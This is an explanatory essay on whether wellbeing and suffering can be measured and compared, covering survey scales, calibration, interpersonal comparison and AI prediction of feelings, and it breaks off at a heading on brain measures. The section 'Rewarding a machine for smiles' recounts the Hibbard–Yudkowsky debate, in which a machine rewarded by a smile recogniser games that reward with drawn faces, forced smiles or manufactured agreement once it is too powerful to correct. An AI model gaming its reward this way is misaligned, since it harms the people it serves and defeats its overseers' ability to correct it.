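A more sceptical reading is that disabled people rate their lives against a lower standard, perhaps comparing themselves with other patients or with the worst months after an accident. This could affect reports of mood too, if "very happy" comes to mean something milder. Richard Lucas's *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007) gives some reason to doubt that people adapt completely. It used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, more for people with more severe disabilities, and recovered little over the following years.

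These findings are compatible, because Albrecht and Devlieger asked how well people's lives were going and Lucas measured how much that had changed. A person can fall from 8 to 6.5 and still call life good. A high score also doesn't mean that help would be worthless. Someone who uses a wheelchair may rate her life at 8 and still be much better off with a lift in her building. An assistant that looked only at her score would conclude that she needs no help, and one that relied on healthy people's guesses would underestimate how good her life already is. Surveys can't settle the further dispute over whether wants that people have adapted to hardship should count in full, because that dispute is about who sets the standard.

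### Can people tell how they feel?

Some philosophers doubt that people can reliably judge even their present feelings. Dan Haybron argues in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007) that people often fail to notice how they feel, particularly when the feeling is constant. A person can get used to a whining refrigerator and realise only when it stops that the noise had been making them tense. Low-level anxiety that has lasted for years might escape notice in the same way. *How Well Can We Measure Well-Being?* (Lu-Lerner, 2020) quotes Haybron's claim that some experiences "exceed our powers of discernment even while they are occurring", but still concludes that personal reports may be the most relevant evidence we can easily get.

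In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often badly wrong about their current conscious experience, even when they attend to it carefully. For example, many people believe that they see a wide area clearly, but if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, they can't identify it until it is almost in the centre. He makes a similar argument about emotion. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he looks inward, finds no anger and denies it, but he thinks that she is usually right.

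These arguments probably count more against reports of mood than against reports of severe pain, which is hard to overlook. If Joan says that her back is agony, her assistant has little reason to doubt her, but if she says that she has felt fine all year, she may have stopped noticing that she is lonely. This is a problem for the assistant, because mild, lasting unhappiness is just what a busy person would want it to notice.

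Another objection is that nobody can check whether one feeling is twice as strong as another, as we can with lengths by laying rods end to end. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* traces the usual practice of treating ratings as measurements to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who redefined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. On that definition, Joan's 7 is a measurement simply because she followed the instructions, whether or not it corresponds to any quantity in her.

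### Reports that predict what people do

If the numbers were arbitrary, they should not predict anything. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested this with roughly 700,000 observations from surveys that questioned the same people in Germany, Britain and Australia every year for decades. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia and from 1 to 7 in Britain. Kaiser and Oswald then looked at whether each person had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the following year.

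Less satisfied people were more likely to leave in all four areas of life and all three countries. The pattern remained in comparisons of the same person across years, adjusted for changes in income, family and other circumstances. It therefore can't be explained by gloomy people both giving low scores and leaving more often.

Kaiser and Oswald also compared the single satisfaction score with a set of verifiable facts about the person, including income, education, employment, marital status and number of children. The score predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For separations in Germany, the model with the satisfaction score explained 15.4 per cent of the variation, and the model with the other facts explained 15.1 per cent. Both models also included age, survey year and fixed differences between people, so the score did not account for the full 15.4 per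 cent. The score did much better for British job changes, at 4.4 against 2.0 per cent, and worse for Australian house moves, at 19.5 against 22.0 per cent.

Most of the relationships were also close to straight lines, so each point lower in satisfaction went with a roughly similar rise in the chance of leaving. Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people somehow use the numbers systematically. The straight lines are weaker evidence that the steps between the numbers are equal, because nobody knows how the chance of leaving depends on the underlying feeling. If people put up with mild unhappiness and leave only when things get very bad, a straight line between score and the chance of leaving would mean that the steps are unequal.

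Predicting an action also differs from measuring a feeling. A woman who has decided to leave her husband may rate her marriage a 3 partly because of that decision. Benjamin and colleagues' survey of job and career choices also suggested that people sometimes choose what they expect to make them less happy. Hospital stays are a different case, because illness can both lower people's satisfaction with their health and put them in hospital.

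In the pain experiments, remembered pain was the better predictor of behaviour, though it barely reflected how long the pain had lasted. The students' choices of which trial to repeat closely followed which one they remembered as less uncomfortable. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' ratings afterwards predicted whether they would come back, while the pain they had reported during the procedure did not. A developer who checked self-reports only against people's later behaviour would therefore choose the remembered ratings, and an assistant trained on them would have little reason to make Joan's treatment shorter.

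## Can different people's wellbeing be put on one scale?

Joan's ratings can help predict what she will do, and an assistant that serves only her may not need much more. But many systems serve a lot of people. Suppose Joan and Peter go to the same clinic, which has one physiotherapy appointment left this month. The clinic's scheduling program predicts that the appointment would raise Joan's rating of her life from 3 to 5 out of 10, or Peter's from 5 to 8. If the program maximises the average rating, it will give Peter the appointment, because he would gain three points and Joan only two. This is the right choice only if Peter's three points are worth more than Joan's two.

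### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

We can find out how much information a set of numbers contains by asking which changes would leave that information intact. The finishing places in a race are ordinal, so any change that keeps their order, such as replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 5, 40, loses nothing.

Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale, so we can multiply every reading by the same positive number and add a constant, as we do when we convert to Fahrenheit. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 15 °C in both Celsius and Fahrenheit (18 °F against 9 °F). But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 °F. Length is on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so we can multiply every length by the same positive number but not add a constant. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

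Comparing two people also requires their scales to have something in common. How much depends on the claim:

| Claim | What Joan's and Peter's scales must share |
|---|---|
| Joan is worse off than Peter | Levels: a higher number means a better state, whoever reports it |
| Joan would gain more than Peter | The size of a unit |
| One plan gives the two of them a higher total than another | The size of a unit |
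| Together they have more happiness than suffering | The size of a unit and the zero point |

An ordinal scale is enough for the first claim, if both people use the same one. The zero point doesn't matter when comparing plans for the same people, because adding 3 to all of Joan's numbers would raise every plan's total by 3. But it matters for the last claim. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) gives an example in which Ann's suffering is twice as large as the happiness of each of three other people. The total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, which is positive. It would stay positive if we doubled every number, but lowering every number by 1 would make it −3.

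### Why ordered answers cannot rank averages

A long-running American survey asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Suppose half the people in group A answer "not too happy" and half answer "very happy", while everyone in group B answers "pretty happy". Which group is happier on average depends on how we score the answers.

| Scores for the three answers | Average in A | Average in B | Happier group |
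|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 | B |

All three sets of scores keep the answers in order, so the answers themselves give no reason to prefer one set.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects comparisons of average happiness in general. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. With three possible answers and no further assumptions, we can be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Real groups almost never meet these conditions, which ensure that if we lined up each group from least to most happy, each person in A would have given a higher answer than the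 person at the same position in B.

Researchers usually get further by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. They can then estimate each group's mean, μ, and its variance, σ², which measures how spread out the group is. But the bell curve is only one way of assigning numbers to feelings. If we stretch the top of the scale by replacing each person's happiness h with e^(ch), the order of people stays the same and the group average becomes:

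exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Stretching the top favours the group with more variance, because it has more people at the top. The two groups tie when:

c = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.44. A is ahead on the bell curve, but stretching the top of the scale puts B ahead once c exceeds 0.4/0.44, or about 0.91. At that point, happiness in both groups would still be less skewed than income in the United States. If the group with the higher variance is ahead, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead. The ranking is safe from such reversals only when the variances are exactly equal.

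In an empirical appendix published in 2018, Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and found transformations that reversed them. One was that Americans have become slightly less happy as the country has grown richer. Stretching the bottom of the scale turned this fall into a rise at c = 0.68, but the rise was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level until c = 2.25.

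Bond and Lang also asked whether different groups use the answers in the same way. When a survey offers only three answers, researchers can't tell whether men are happier than women or have a lower standard for calling themselves happy. When surveys offered four or more, Bond and Lang could test whether the groups shared a standard, and they rejected this every time. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so it doesn't show what people's standards are.

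Fabian et al. (2024) show that ordered probit, a statistical method designed for ordered answers, implies equal steps between answers whenever the reported answers follow a bell curve, because the method itself assumes a bell curve. Economists had often hoped to avoid assuming equal steps by using this method.

### How people space the answers

Scoring the three answers 1, 2 and 1,000 would also keep their order, but hardly anyone can mean them that way. Researchers can set aside such rescalings if people space the answers fairly evenly.

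Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this with 1,127 British and American adults. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. The sliders started in random positions, so that people wouldn't simply accept an even spacing. The researchers summarised each person's spacing as:

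C = (standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 if all the steps between answers are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. With three answers, C is the difference between the two steps divided by the length of the scale. Scoring the answers 1, 2 and 4 gives steps of 1 and 2 on a scale of length 3, so C = 1/3.

The average C was about 0.17, whereas leaving the sliders in their random positions would have given about 0.3. More than a third of the participants who passed the checks said they meant the steps to be exactly equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods gave similar results. For example, when people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, the implied C was about 0.14. These values show that the spacing was fairly, but not perfectly, even.

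Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60 per cent could change sign under any spacing of the answers that kept their order, but only about 25 per cent could if C stayed below 0.2. Almost none of the papers' statistically significant main estimates could reverse in this way. Bond and Lang are therefore right that ordered answers alone show very little, but their most alarming examples often depend on a spacing that few people seem to use.

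The relative sizes of effects were much less secure, and a system that trades one person's gain against another's depends on them. Suppose each step below 5 is worth two units of wellbeing and each step above 5 is worth one. Joan's rise from 3 to 5 is then worth four units and Peter's rise from 5 to 8 only three, so Joan should get the appointment. This spacing has a C of just 0.11, which is lower than the average person's.

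The slider task also can't show that feelings come in amounts. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* treats whether happiness and pain have magnitudes as a separate question from whether people's answers track them. A participant who spaces the sliders evenly shows us how she thinks of the numbers, but we still have to assume that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in how she feels.

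Some researchers compare medians instead of averages, because stretching a scale doesn't change which of two groups has the higher median. But if one user in ten fell from 6 to 0, the median usually wouldn't change, and a careful system should detect such cases. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer suggest using response times. People tend to answer faster when they are far from the boundary between two answers, so response times can show how feelings vary among people who chose the same answer.

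### Correcting for each person's use of numbers

Even if everyone spaced the answers evenly, Joan might answer 7 and Peter 5 when their lives are going equally well. To look for such differences, researchers can ask everyone to read the same vignette, a short description of an imaginary person, and rate how well that person's life is going. If Joan gives a higher rating than Peter, she probably gives higher ratings in general. But she may also feel more sympathy for the person, or fill in missing details from her own life.

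Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore added questions with nothing to sympathise with, such as how dark a circle is. They asked 3,358 online participants 18 calibration questions, including some vignettes, and found that two numbers described each person's use of the scale fairly well. A shifter shows how far someone's answers are above or below the average person's, and a stretcher shows how much of the scale they use:

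rating = shifter + stretcher × (rating the average person would give)

Suppose the average person rates three circles at 30, 50 and 70 out of 100. Joan rates them 50, 60 and 70, so her stretcher is 0.5 and her shifter is 35. Peter rates them 20, 50 and 80, so his stretcher is 1.5 and his shifter is −25. If Joan's life satisfaction then rises from 60 to 65 and Peter's from 50 to 65, both have gone from 50 to 60 on the average person's scale. Peter's 15-point gain looked three times as large as Joan's 5-point gain only because he spreads his ratings over more of the scale.

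The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with factors such as age and income, but it changed several results for anxiety. It had the largest effect on measured inequality in wellbeing. The variation between people fell by more than half after Benjamin and colleagues removed both differences in scale use and random error. The correction also brought people's ratings of their own height closer to their actual height, which is good evidence that it removes a real distortion.

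Calibration is less useful for an assistant that serves one person. With a realistic number of calibration questions, estimates for individuals are noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other statistics for groups. Only about half of the variation in people's shifters persisted when they answered again about seven weeks later. About two-fifths of the differences in scale use were specific to the kind of question, so someone may rate circles like everybody else but still understate her pain. Asking Joan and Peter to rate the same pinprick wouldn't solve this, because different ratings might mean that it really hurt one of them more.

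A few people fit neither the shifter nor the stretcher pattern. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some respondents use only a few favourite numbers on the scale, and that education helps predict who does this. Ignoring this habit makes extra income seem to matter less for life satisfaction than it does.

### Can anyone compare two people's feelings?

Calibration can correct how people use numbers, but some economists deny that different people's satisfaction can be compared scientifically. Lionel Robbins defended this view in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Joan can compare two of her own evenings, and we can watch which one she chooses to repeat, but nobody can compare her satisfaction with Peter's by observation. In 1938 Robbins retold a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied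 that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but thought that no observation could prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of happiness was an ethical assumption.

Robbins's argument is a strong objection to systems that learn from choices. Economists can build an interval scale for Joan from the gambles she accepts, but the size of its unit is arbitrary. Multiplying all her values by ten is harmless while an assistant serves only Joan, but it makes her count ten times as much in a total that includes Peter.

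John Harsanyi, another economist, thought that people could make the comparison by imagining an exchange of places. In his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, an impartial observer chooses between social arrangements as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. She has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. For the clinic, she would picture a one-in-two chance of being Joan, with Joan's back and Joan's wish for relief, and a one-in-two chance of being Peter, with his contracts and his dread of a fogged mind. If she follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, she will pick the arrangement with the highest average utility:

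(1/n) × (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n)

This gives everyone's utility a common unit, because one person is now weighing all the lives. But two observers may weigh them differently. A translator would probably find Peter's foggy morning worse than a retired swimmer would, and if each observer took on all of Peter's tastes, it is hard to say what would remain of the observer to make the comparison. Harsanyi answered that the same basic psychological laws apply to everyone, so observers who knew enough about how Joan and Peter came to be as they are would agree. His answer is easier to believe about pain, where people have similar nervous systems, than about whether an interesting job is worth more to one person than a large family is to another.

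### What happens when everyone gets the same range

Many methods avoid the problem by normalising, which means giving each person's values the same range. A common formula is:

normalised value = (value − person's lowest) / (person's highest − person's lowest)

For each person, the worst thing that can happen then counts as 0 and the best as 1. Gölz and colleagues also put everyone's values between 0 and 1 when they calculate how much welfare can be lost through training.

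Suppose we could measure Joan's and Peter's feelings on a true common scale. Joan has had cluster headaches, which are attacks of extreme pain around one eye, so her feelings run from −100 to 10, while Peter's run from −10 to 10. One treatment would relieve 40 units of Joan's pain, and another would relieve 10 units of Peter's. Normalising divides each amount by the person's own range, which hides how much worse Joan's worst pain is than Peter's. Her relief becomes 40/110, or 0.36, and his becomes 10/20, or 0.5. The system would therefore treat Peter, although Joan's relief is four times as large.

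Normalising does stop people from gaining influence by exaggerating, and it gives each person a similar say, much as one vote each does. It would also be the right correction if Joan and Peter felt much the same range of things and only used different numbers for them. But we can't tell from the ratings alone whether their ranges of feeling are similar, and normalising means acting as if they are.

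Pain scales have a similar problem, because 10 stands for the worst pain the person rating it can imagine. Someone who has had cluster headaches can probably imagine worse pain than someone whose worst injury was a broken wrist, so a pain the first person rates 5 may be worse than one the second rates 7.

### How far beyond ordinary pain does agony go?

Some people think the steps near the top of a pain scale cover much larger differences in intensity than the steps near the bottom. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute argued that the worst experiences are many times more intense than ordinary bad ones. If each point on a ten-point scale doubled the intensity, a pain of 10 would be 32 times as bad as a pain of 5. Reducing one person's pain from 10 to 9 would then remove 2¹⁰ − 2⁹ = 512 units, while curing a pain of 5 would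 remove only 2⁵ − 2⁰ = 31. Anyone who ranked treatments by total units removed would choose that one-point reduction over curing sixteen people with a pain of 5.

The evidence for such a scale is weak. Gómez-Emilsson relied partly on a small online survey that asked people how much more intense their strongest experiences were than others they remembered. Their answers depend on memory and on what they mean by "ten times worse", which is what is in doubt. S. S. Stevens had found earlier that people's numerical judgements of electric shocks rose much faster than the current, but this also measures how people assign numbers. In a 2021 survey led by Mark Burish, cluster headache patients rated their attacks at 9.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.2 for childbirth. These ratings are good evidence that the attacks hurt more, but they don't show whether the difference is modest or enormous.

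Kaiser and Lepinteur's results don't refute the claim either, because their participants were deciding how far apart to place the answers to a question about life satisfaction, and probably few of them were in agony at the time. Even someone who doubts the doubling scale has reason not to assume that the step from 9 to 10 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

### Is there an exact amount of suffering?

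So far the difficulty has been finding out how much people suffer. Knutsson doubts that happiness and suffering come in amounts that can be added up across people, though he accepts that one experience can be worse than another.

One of his reasons is that good and bad things may be too different to share a unit. It hardly makes sense to say that the closeness of someone's friendships is five times the extent to which other people deceive her. Perhaps it makes no more sense to say that Joan's pleasure in choir singing is five times the size of Peter's backache.

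Anyone who claims that wellbeing comes in amounts has to say what the unit is. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed the idea. Knutsson objects that if Adam notices twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob, he may just be better at telling his feelings apart. A wine taster who can distinguish forty grades of sourness doesn't suffer more from bad wine than a guest who can distinguish four. Tännsjö accepts that finer sensibility counts for more, and thinks hedonists should accept this too. He also counts differences too small to notice directly. If a person can't tell A from B or B from C, but can tell that C is worse than A, then B must lie between them.

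A brain scanner wouldn't settle the matter either. Before it could show that Joan is suffering twice as much as Peter is enjoying himself, someone would have to decide which brain activity counts as twice as much. Knutsson concludes that when people put numbers on happiness and suffering and add them up, the numbers partly reflect how much those people think each experience matters.

Knutsson's case is strongest for the questions he mainly has in mind, such as whether all the happiness in a population of wild animals outweighs all the suffering. It is weaker for comparisons between similar experiences. If Joan is having a cluster headache and Peter has stubbed his toe, it seems a plain fact that Joan is in more pain, and someone who denied it would be making a mistake rather than expressing different values. Knutsson acknowledges that others disagree. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, for example,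 has argued from evolutionary biology that happiness can be measured on a single scale for everyone.

### What this means for a system that adds up its users

A system trained to maximise total welfare has an objective of this form:

total = w_1 × u_1 + w_2 × u_2 + … + w_n × u_n

Here u is each user's measured welfare and w is the weight that converts it to a common unit. Developers who average their users' ratings set every w to 1. If Robbins or Knutsson is right, choosing these weights is partly an ethical decision, and more data will not replace it. Pooling preference comparisons makes the problem worse because it discards the strength of each person's preference before anyone has chosen a weight.

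Many decisions don't need exact weights. Amartya Sen pointed out that we can be confident that Nero gained less from burning Rome than the other Romans lost, without knowing exactly how to compare them. A developer could try a range of weights and see whether the answer changes. Suppose one of Joan's points might be worth anything from half to twice as much as one of Peter's. If an appointment would raise Joan by four points and Peter by one, she should get it, because she gains more even at half weight. But if it would raise Joan by two and Peter by three, she should get it only if each of her points is worth more than 1.5 of his. The range includes values above and below 1.5, so the ratings don't determine who should get the appointment.

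A system could instead give priority to whoever is worst off. This requires a shared ranking of states from worse to better, but not a measure of how much each person would gain. But Joan would then get the appointment even if it helped her only slightly and would have let Peter go back to work. The system would still have to establish that Joan is worse off, and it can infer that from her 3 and Peter's 5 only if they use the numbers in roughly the same way.

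## Can AI predict suffering and wellbeing from text, faces and bodies?

People often show how they feel without being asked. Joan winces when she gets out of a chair, and her messages get shorter on bad days. A system that could read these signs wouldn't need to interrupt her with questions, and it might help people who can't answer them.

### Rewarding a machine for smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed first training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the trained recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward, so that the machine would learn to do whatever made people happy. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness. Hibbard warned against reducing everyone's happiness to a single number, because a machine that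 maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to value each person as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the proposal would end in disaster. In a 2003 email exchange, he argued that people given a euphoric drug would register as happy on the recogniser, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. By 2006 his example was a galaxy covered in molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that this scenario assumes a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a drawing from a face.

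Yudkowsky answered in a June 2006 email that the machine might distinguish real smiles from drawings perfectly well and still receive its reward for the drawings, because the reward comes from the recogniser, not from what the designers intended. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody shows the recogniser one and labels it "not a smile". Once the machine can make them, it is too late to correct it.

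Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* also argues that a set of labelled examples is compatible with many ways of classifying new ones. For instance, three black-or-white pixels can form 8 pictures, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. If we label five of the pictures, 2³ = 8 ways of sorting still fit all our labels. For each of the other three pictures, four of these ways count it as a smile and four don't. Real photographs have far more pixels and leave far more possibilities open. Which one a learner arrives at depends on how it generalises, just as an assistant needs assumptions about people before it can infer what they want from their choices.

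So a recogniser's accuracy on photographs doesn't guarantee that it will be right about things unlike any photograph it has seen. But the argument doesn't show that a trained recogniser would accept molecular faces. That depends on the learner, and designers who thought of the problem could include drawings and dolls among the examples. Hibbard had also revised his proposal in 2004. His email of June 2006 describes a recogniser that keeps learning, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then manufacture things that it would count as people agreeing.

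Yudkowsky's other objection seems harder to answer with mechanical fixes of this kind, because it applies even if Hibbard's recogniser makes no mistakes about smiles. A powerful enough machine could hold people's faces in permanent smiles. These would be real smiles on human faces, but they would no longer be evidence of happiness, because happiness would no longer be causing them. People who took the euphoria drug might feel wonderful, so the objection to it would instead be the one that Nozick's experience machine raises against hedonism.

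### Predicting what viewers feel

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the video models of the time could predict people's feelings from what they were watching. About 13 paid annotators watched each of 61,046 silent clips, which were about 14 seconds long, and said which of 27 emotions it evoked most strongly. A model's answer counted as correct if the emotion it rated highest was among the viewers' top three. The best model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while always answering "amusement" would have been right 35.7 per cent of the time.

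For 26,670 of the clips, annotators also compared pairs and said which was more pleasant. Mazeika and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores the way developers train a chatbot's reward model. The best model picked the more pleasant clip in 86.7 per cent of pairs. Without earlier training to recognise actions in other videos, it managed only 63.4 per cent, so much of its success came from recognising what was happening on screen. Putting three or four clips in the right order was harder, and the best model did so 44.6 per cent of the time.

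The 86.7 per cent also comes from easy cases, because Mazeika and colleagues kept a pair only if at least eight of nine annotators agreed about it. They excluded the pairs that people disagreed about, where a system would need to know who is watching. They discourage using the data to judge how an individual will respond.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

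A model that always predicted the majority's preference could also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so this result doesn't show that the model understands people better than other people do. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people picked at random will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. A model that always chooses the first life will agree with a random person 80 per cent of the time, but it will be wrong about everyone in the other 20 per cent.

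### Guessing the life satisfaction of 64,000 people

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested predictions about individuals on a much larger scale. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, in which people report how satisfied they are with their lives. They wrote a short description of each person based on the person's other answers, such as their age, income, health and how free they felt. Then they asked four language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) to predict from the description how satisfied the person was.

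For comparison, the researchers fitted two kinds of ordinary regression to data from 80 per cent of the people and tested every method on the rest. The regressions were wrong by 1.37 points on average, GPT and Llama by 1.57, and Gemma, the worst of the four language models, by 1.80. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to about 51,000 people's actual satisfaction scores, which the language models were not given. The researchers also asked the language models to answer from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale runs from 1 to 10, and this may have added to the models' error.

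Accuracy varied widely with how people rated their lives. Every method did best for those who gave a rating between 6 and 8, and worst for those who gave 4 or less. Errors also rose, though less sharply, for people near the top of the scale. This pattern was stronger in the language models than in the regressions.

The models also gave too little weight to income and to feeling free when predicting life satisfaction, and too much to unemployment and poor health. All except Claude predicted much higher satisfaction for people with more education, but in the survey, education makes little difference among people with similar incomes, jobs and marriages. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted almost the same slope everywhere.

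The models' predictions nearly erased the differences between countries. After Pataranutaporn and colleagues adjusted for people's circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States average to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most countries were within half a point of the United States, and in Llama's, within about 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models didn't predict this even though each description named the person's country.

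The models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which comes mostly from rich countries with widespread internet access. That is plausible but may not fully explain the errors, because life satisfaction also tends to vary more in poorer countries, which makes it harder for any method to predict. Telling Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa improved its predictions for that region but didn't close the gap. It also changed the predictions for Latin American countries, although the message contained nothing about them.

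### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

To find out how the models make such predictions, Pataranutaporn and colleagues invented facts that no model could have learned. They wrote fake research papers reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and people who have a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They gave a model these papers, then asked it about people with one of these two traits or one of five others that the papers didn't mention. The five others, such as hearing whispers from fairy friends or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, fall between the first two in wording.

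The predictions of GPT and Gemma fell smoothly along the series, so both models predicted some of the benefit of unicorn voices for people with fairy friends. Llama's predictions fell less steadily, and Claude's fell too little to distinguish from chance. Swapping which trait the fake papers praised reversed the trend, and unrelated fake papers produced no trend. The researchers conclude that the models treat similar wording as similar meaning.

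This is less clearly a mistake. Someone who had just read that unicorn voices make people happier, and knew nothing else, might reasonably guess that fairy voices do too. Generalizing from wording becomes harmful when wording is a poor guide to how people live. For instance, "educated" and "successful" often appear together in print, which could be why three of the models predicted such a large benefit from education.

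### Why the unhappiest people are hard to find

A predictor can miss the people who suffer most even if it makes the best possible use of its information. Suppose that life satisfaction in a city follows a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the facts a system has about people explain a quarter of the variation. Its best prediction for Joan is the average satisfaction of everyone who looks like her on paper. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then divides into two parts:

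variance of satisfaction = variance of predictions + variance among people who look alike

4 = 1 + 3

The predictions therefore have a standard deviation of only 1. On average, someone who reports a satisfaction of s gets this prediction:

7 + 0.25 × (s − 7)

The system's predictions are correct on average for people who score 7, but it predicts 5.75 for a person who scores 2. Most people who share her age, income and health are doing fairly well, and the system has no information about what makes her different.

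Now suppose the city offers help to everyone with a predicted satisfaction of 3 or less. Out of 100,000 residents, about 2,300 are actually that unhappy, but the system would predict a score that low for only about 3 people. The city could do better by contacting the 2,300 people with the lowest predictions, whatever their exact values. About 400 of them would be among the unhappiest 2,300, but the city would still miss the other 1,900.

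This is hard to see from the average error. Predicting 7 for everybody would be wrong by about 1.6 points on average, compared with about 1.4 for the system's best predictions. A developer who compared only these figures might think the choice hardly mattered, or that an error of 1.4 points was small enough for the system to be safe.

Newer language models also underestimate how much people's reported wellbeing varies. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six of them in September 2026 to predict the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries. Within income groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 for people's real answers, 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions, and between 0.86 and 1.02 for those of the other five models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini's wider spread doesn't prove that it predicted individuals'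 answers more accurately, since random variation would also widen it.

Regressions also narrowed the spread, as we would expect from the arithmetic. Powdthavee also asked each model for a person's single most likely answer, which is rarely an extreme one. A system that gave a probability for every possible answer could show that two people are both most likely to say 7, but that one is much more likely than the other to say 2.

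The models were better at judging which groups' satisfaction varies most. In the survey, satisfaction varies more among poor people than rich people, and more among unemployed people than people with jobs. All six models reproduced both patterns. They were also broadly right about which income groups have the most people scoring 3 or below, but often wrong about how many. A health service might use such predictions to decide where to send interviewers, but it would still need the interviews to find out who needs help. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025), the journal version of the earlier study, also concludes that predictions should not replace people's own reports.

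### Pain in the face

When a patient is a newborn or has advanced dementia, a carer may have little to go on except behaviour, and the face is an important part of it. Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon studied the faces of people with shoulder pain, and in 2008 published a score based on the movements that go with pain:

score = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening) + (nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising) + eye closure

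Only the stronger movement in each pair of brackets counts. Trained coders rate each of the first three terms from 0 to 5 and eye closure as 0 or 1, so the score runs from 0 to 16. Software can learn to detect the same movements on video. In 2014, Marian Bartlett and colleagues filmed volunteers who either had an arm in ice water or were pretending to be in pain. Their program distinguished real from faked pain 85 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for human observers after training.

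PainChek, a phone app that assesses pain in people with dementia, combines automatic analysis of the face with a carer's answers about things like the patient's voice and movements. Such tools are hard to test on the people who need them most, because those patients can't rate their own pain. Researchers have to compare the scores with ratings from patients who can speak, or with other scales that carers fill in. But dementia may change how a face shows pain, and a carer may overlook the same signs that the app does.

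Faces are also better evidence of sudden pain than of lasting pain. Peter no longer grimaces at his desk, although his back hurts all afternoon. A camera might pick up his pain when he bends to get a pen but miss it for the rest of the day.

### Pain in the brain

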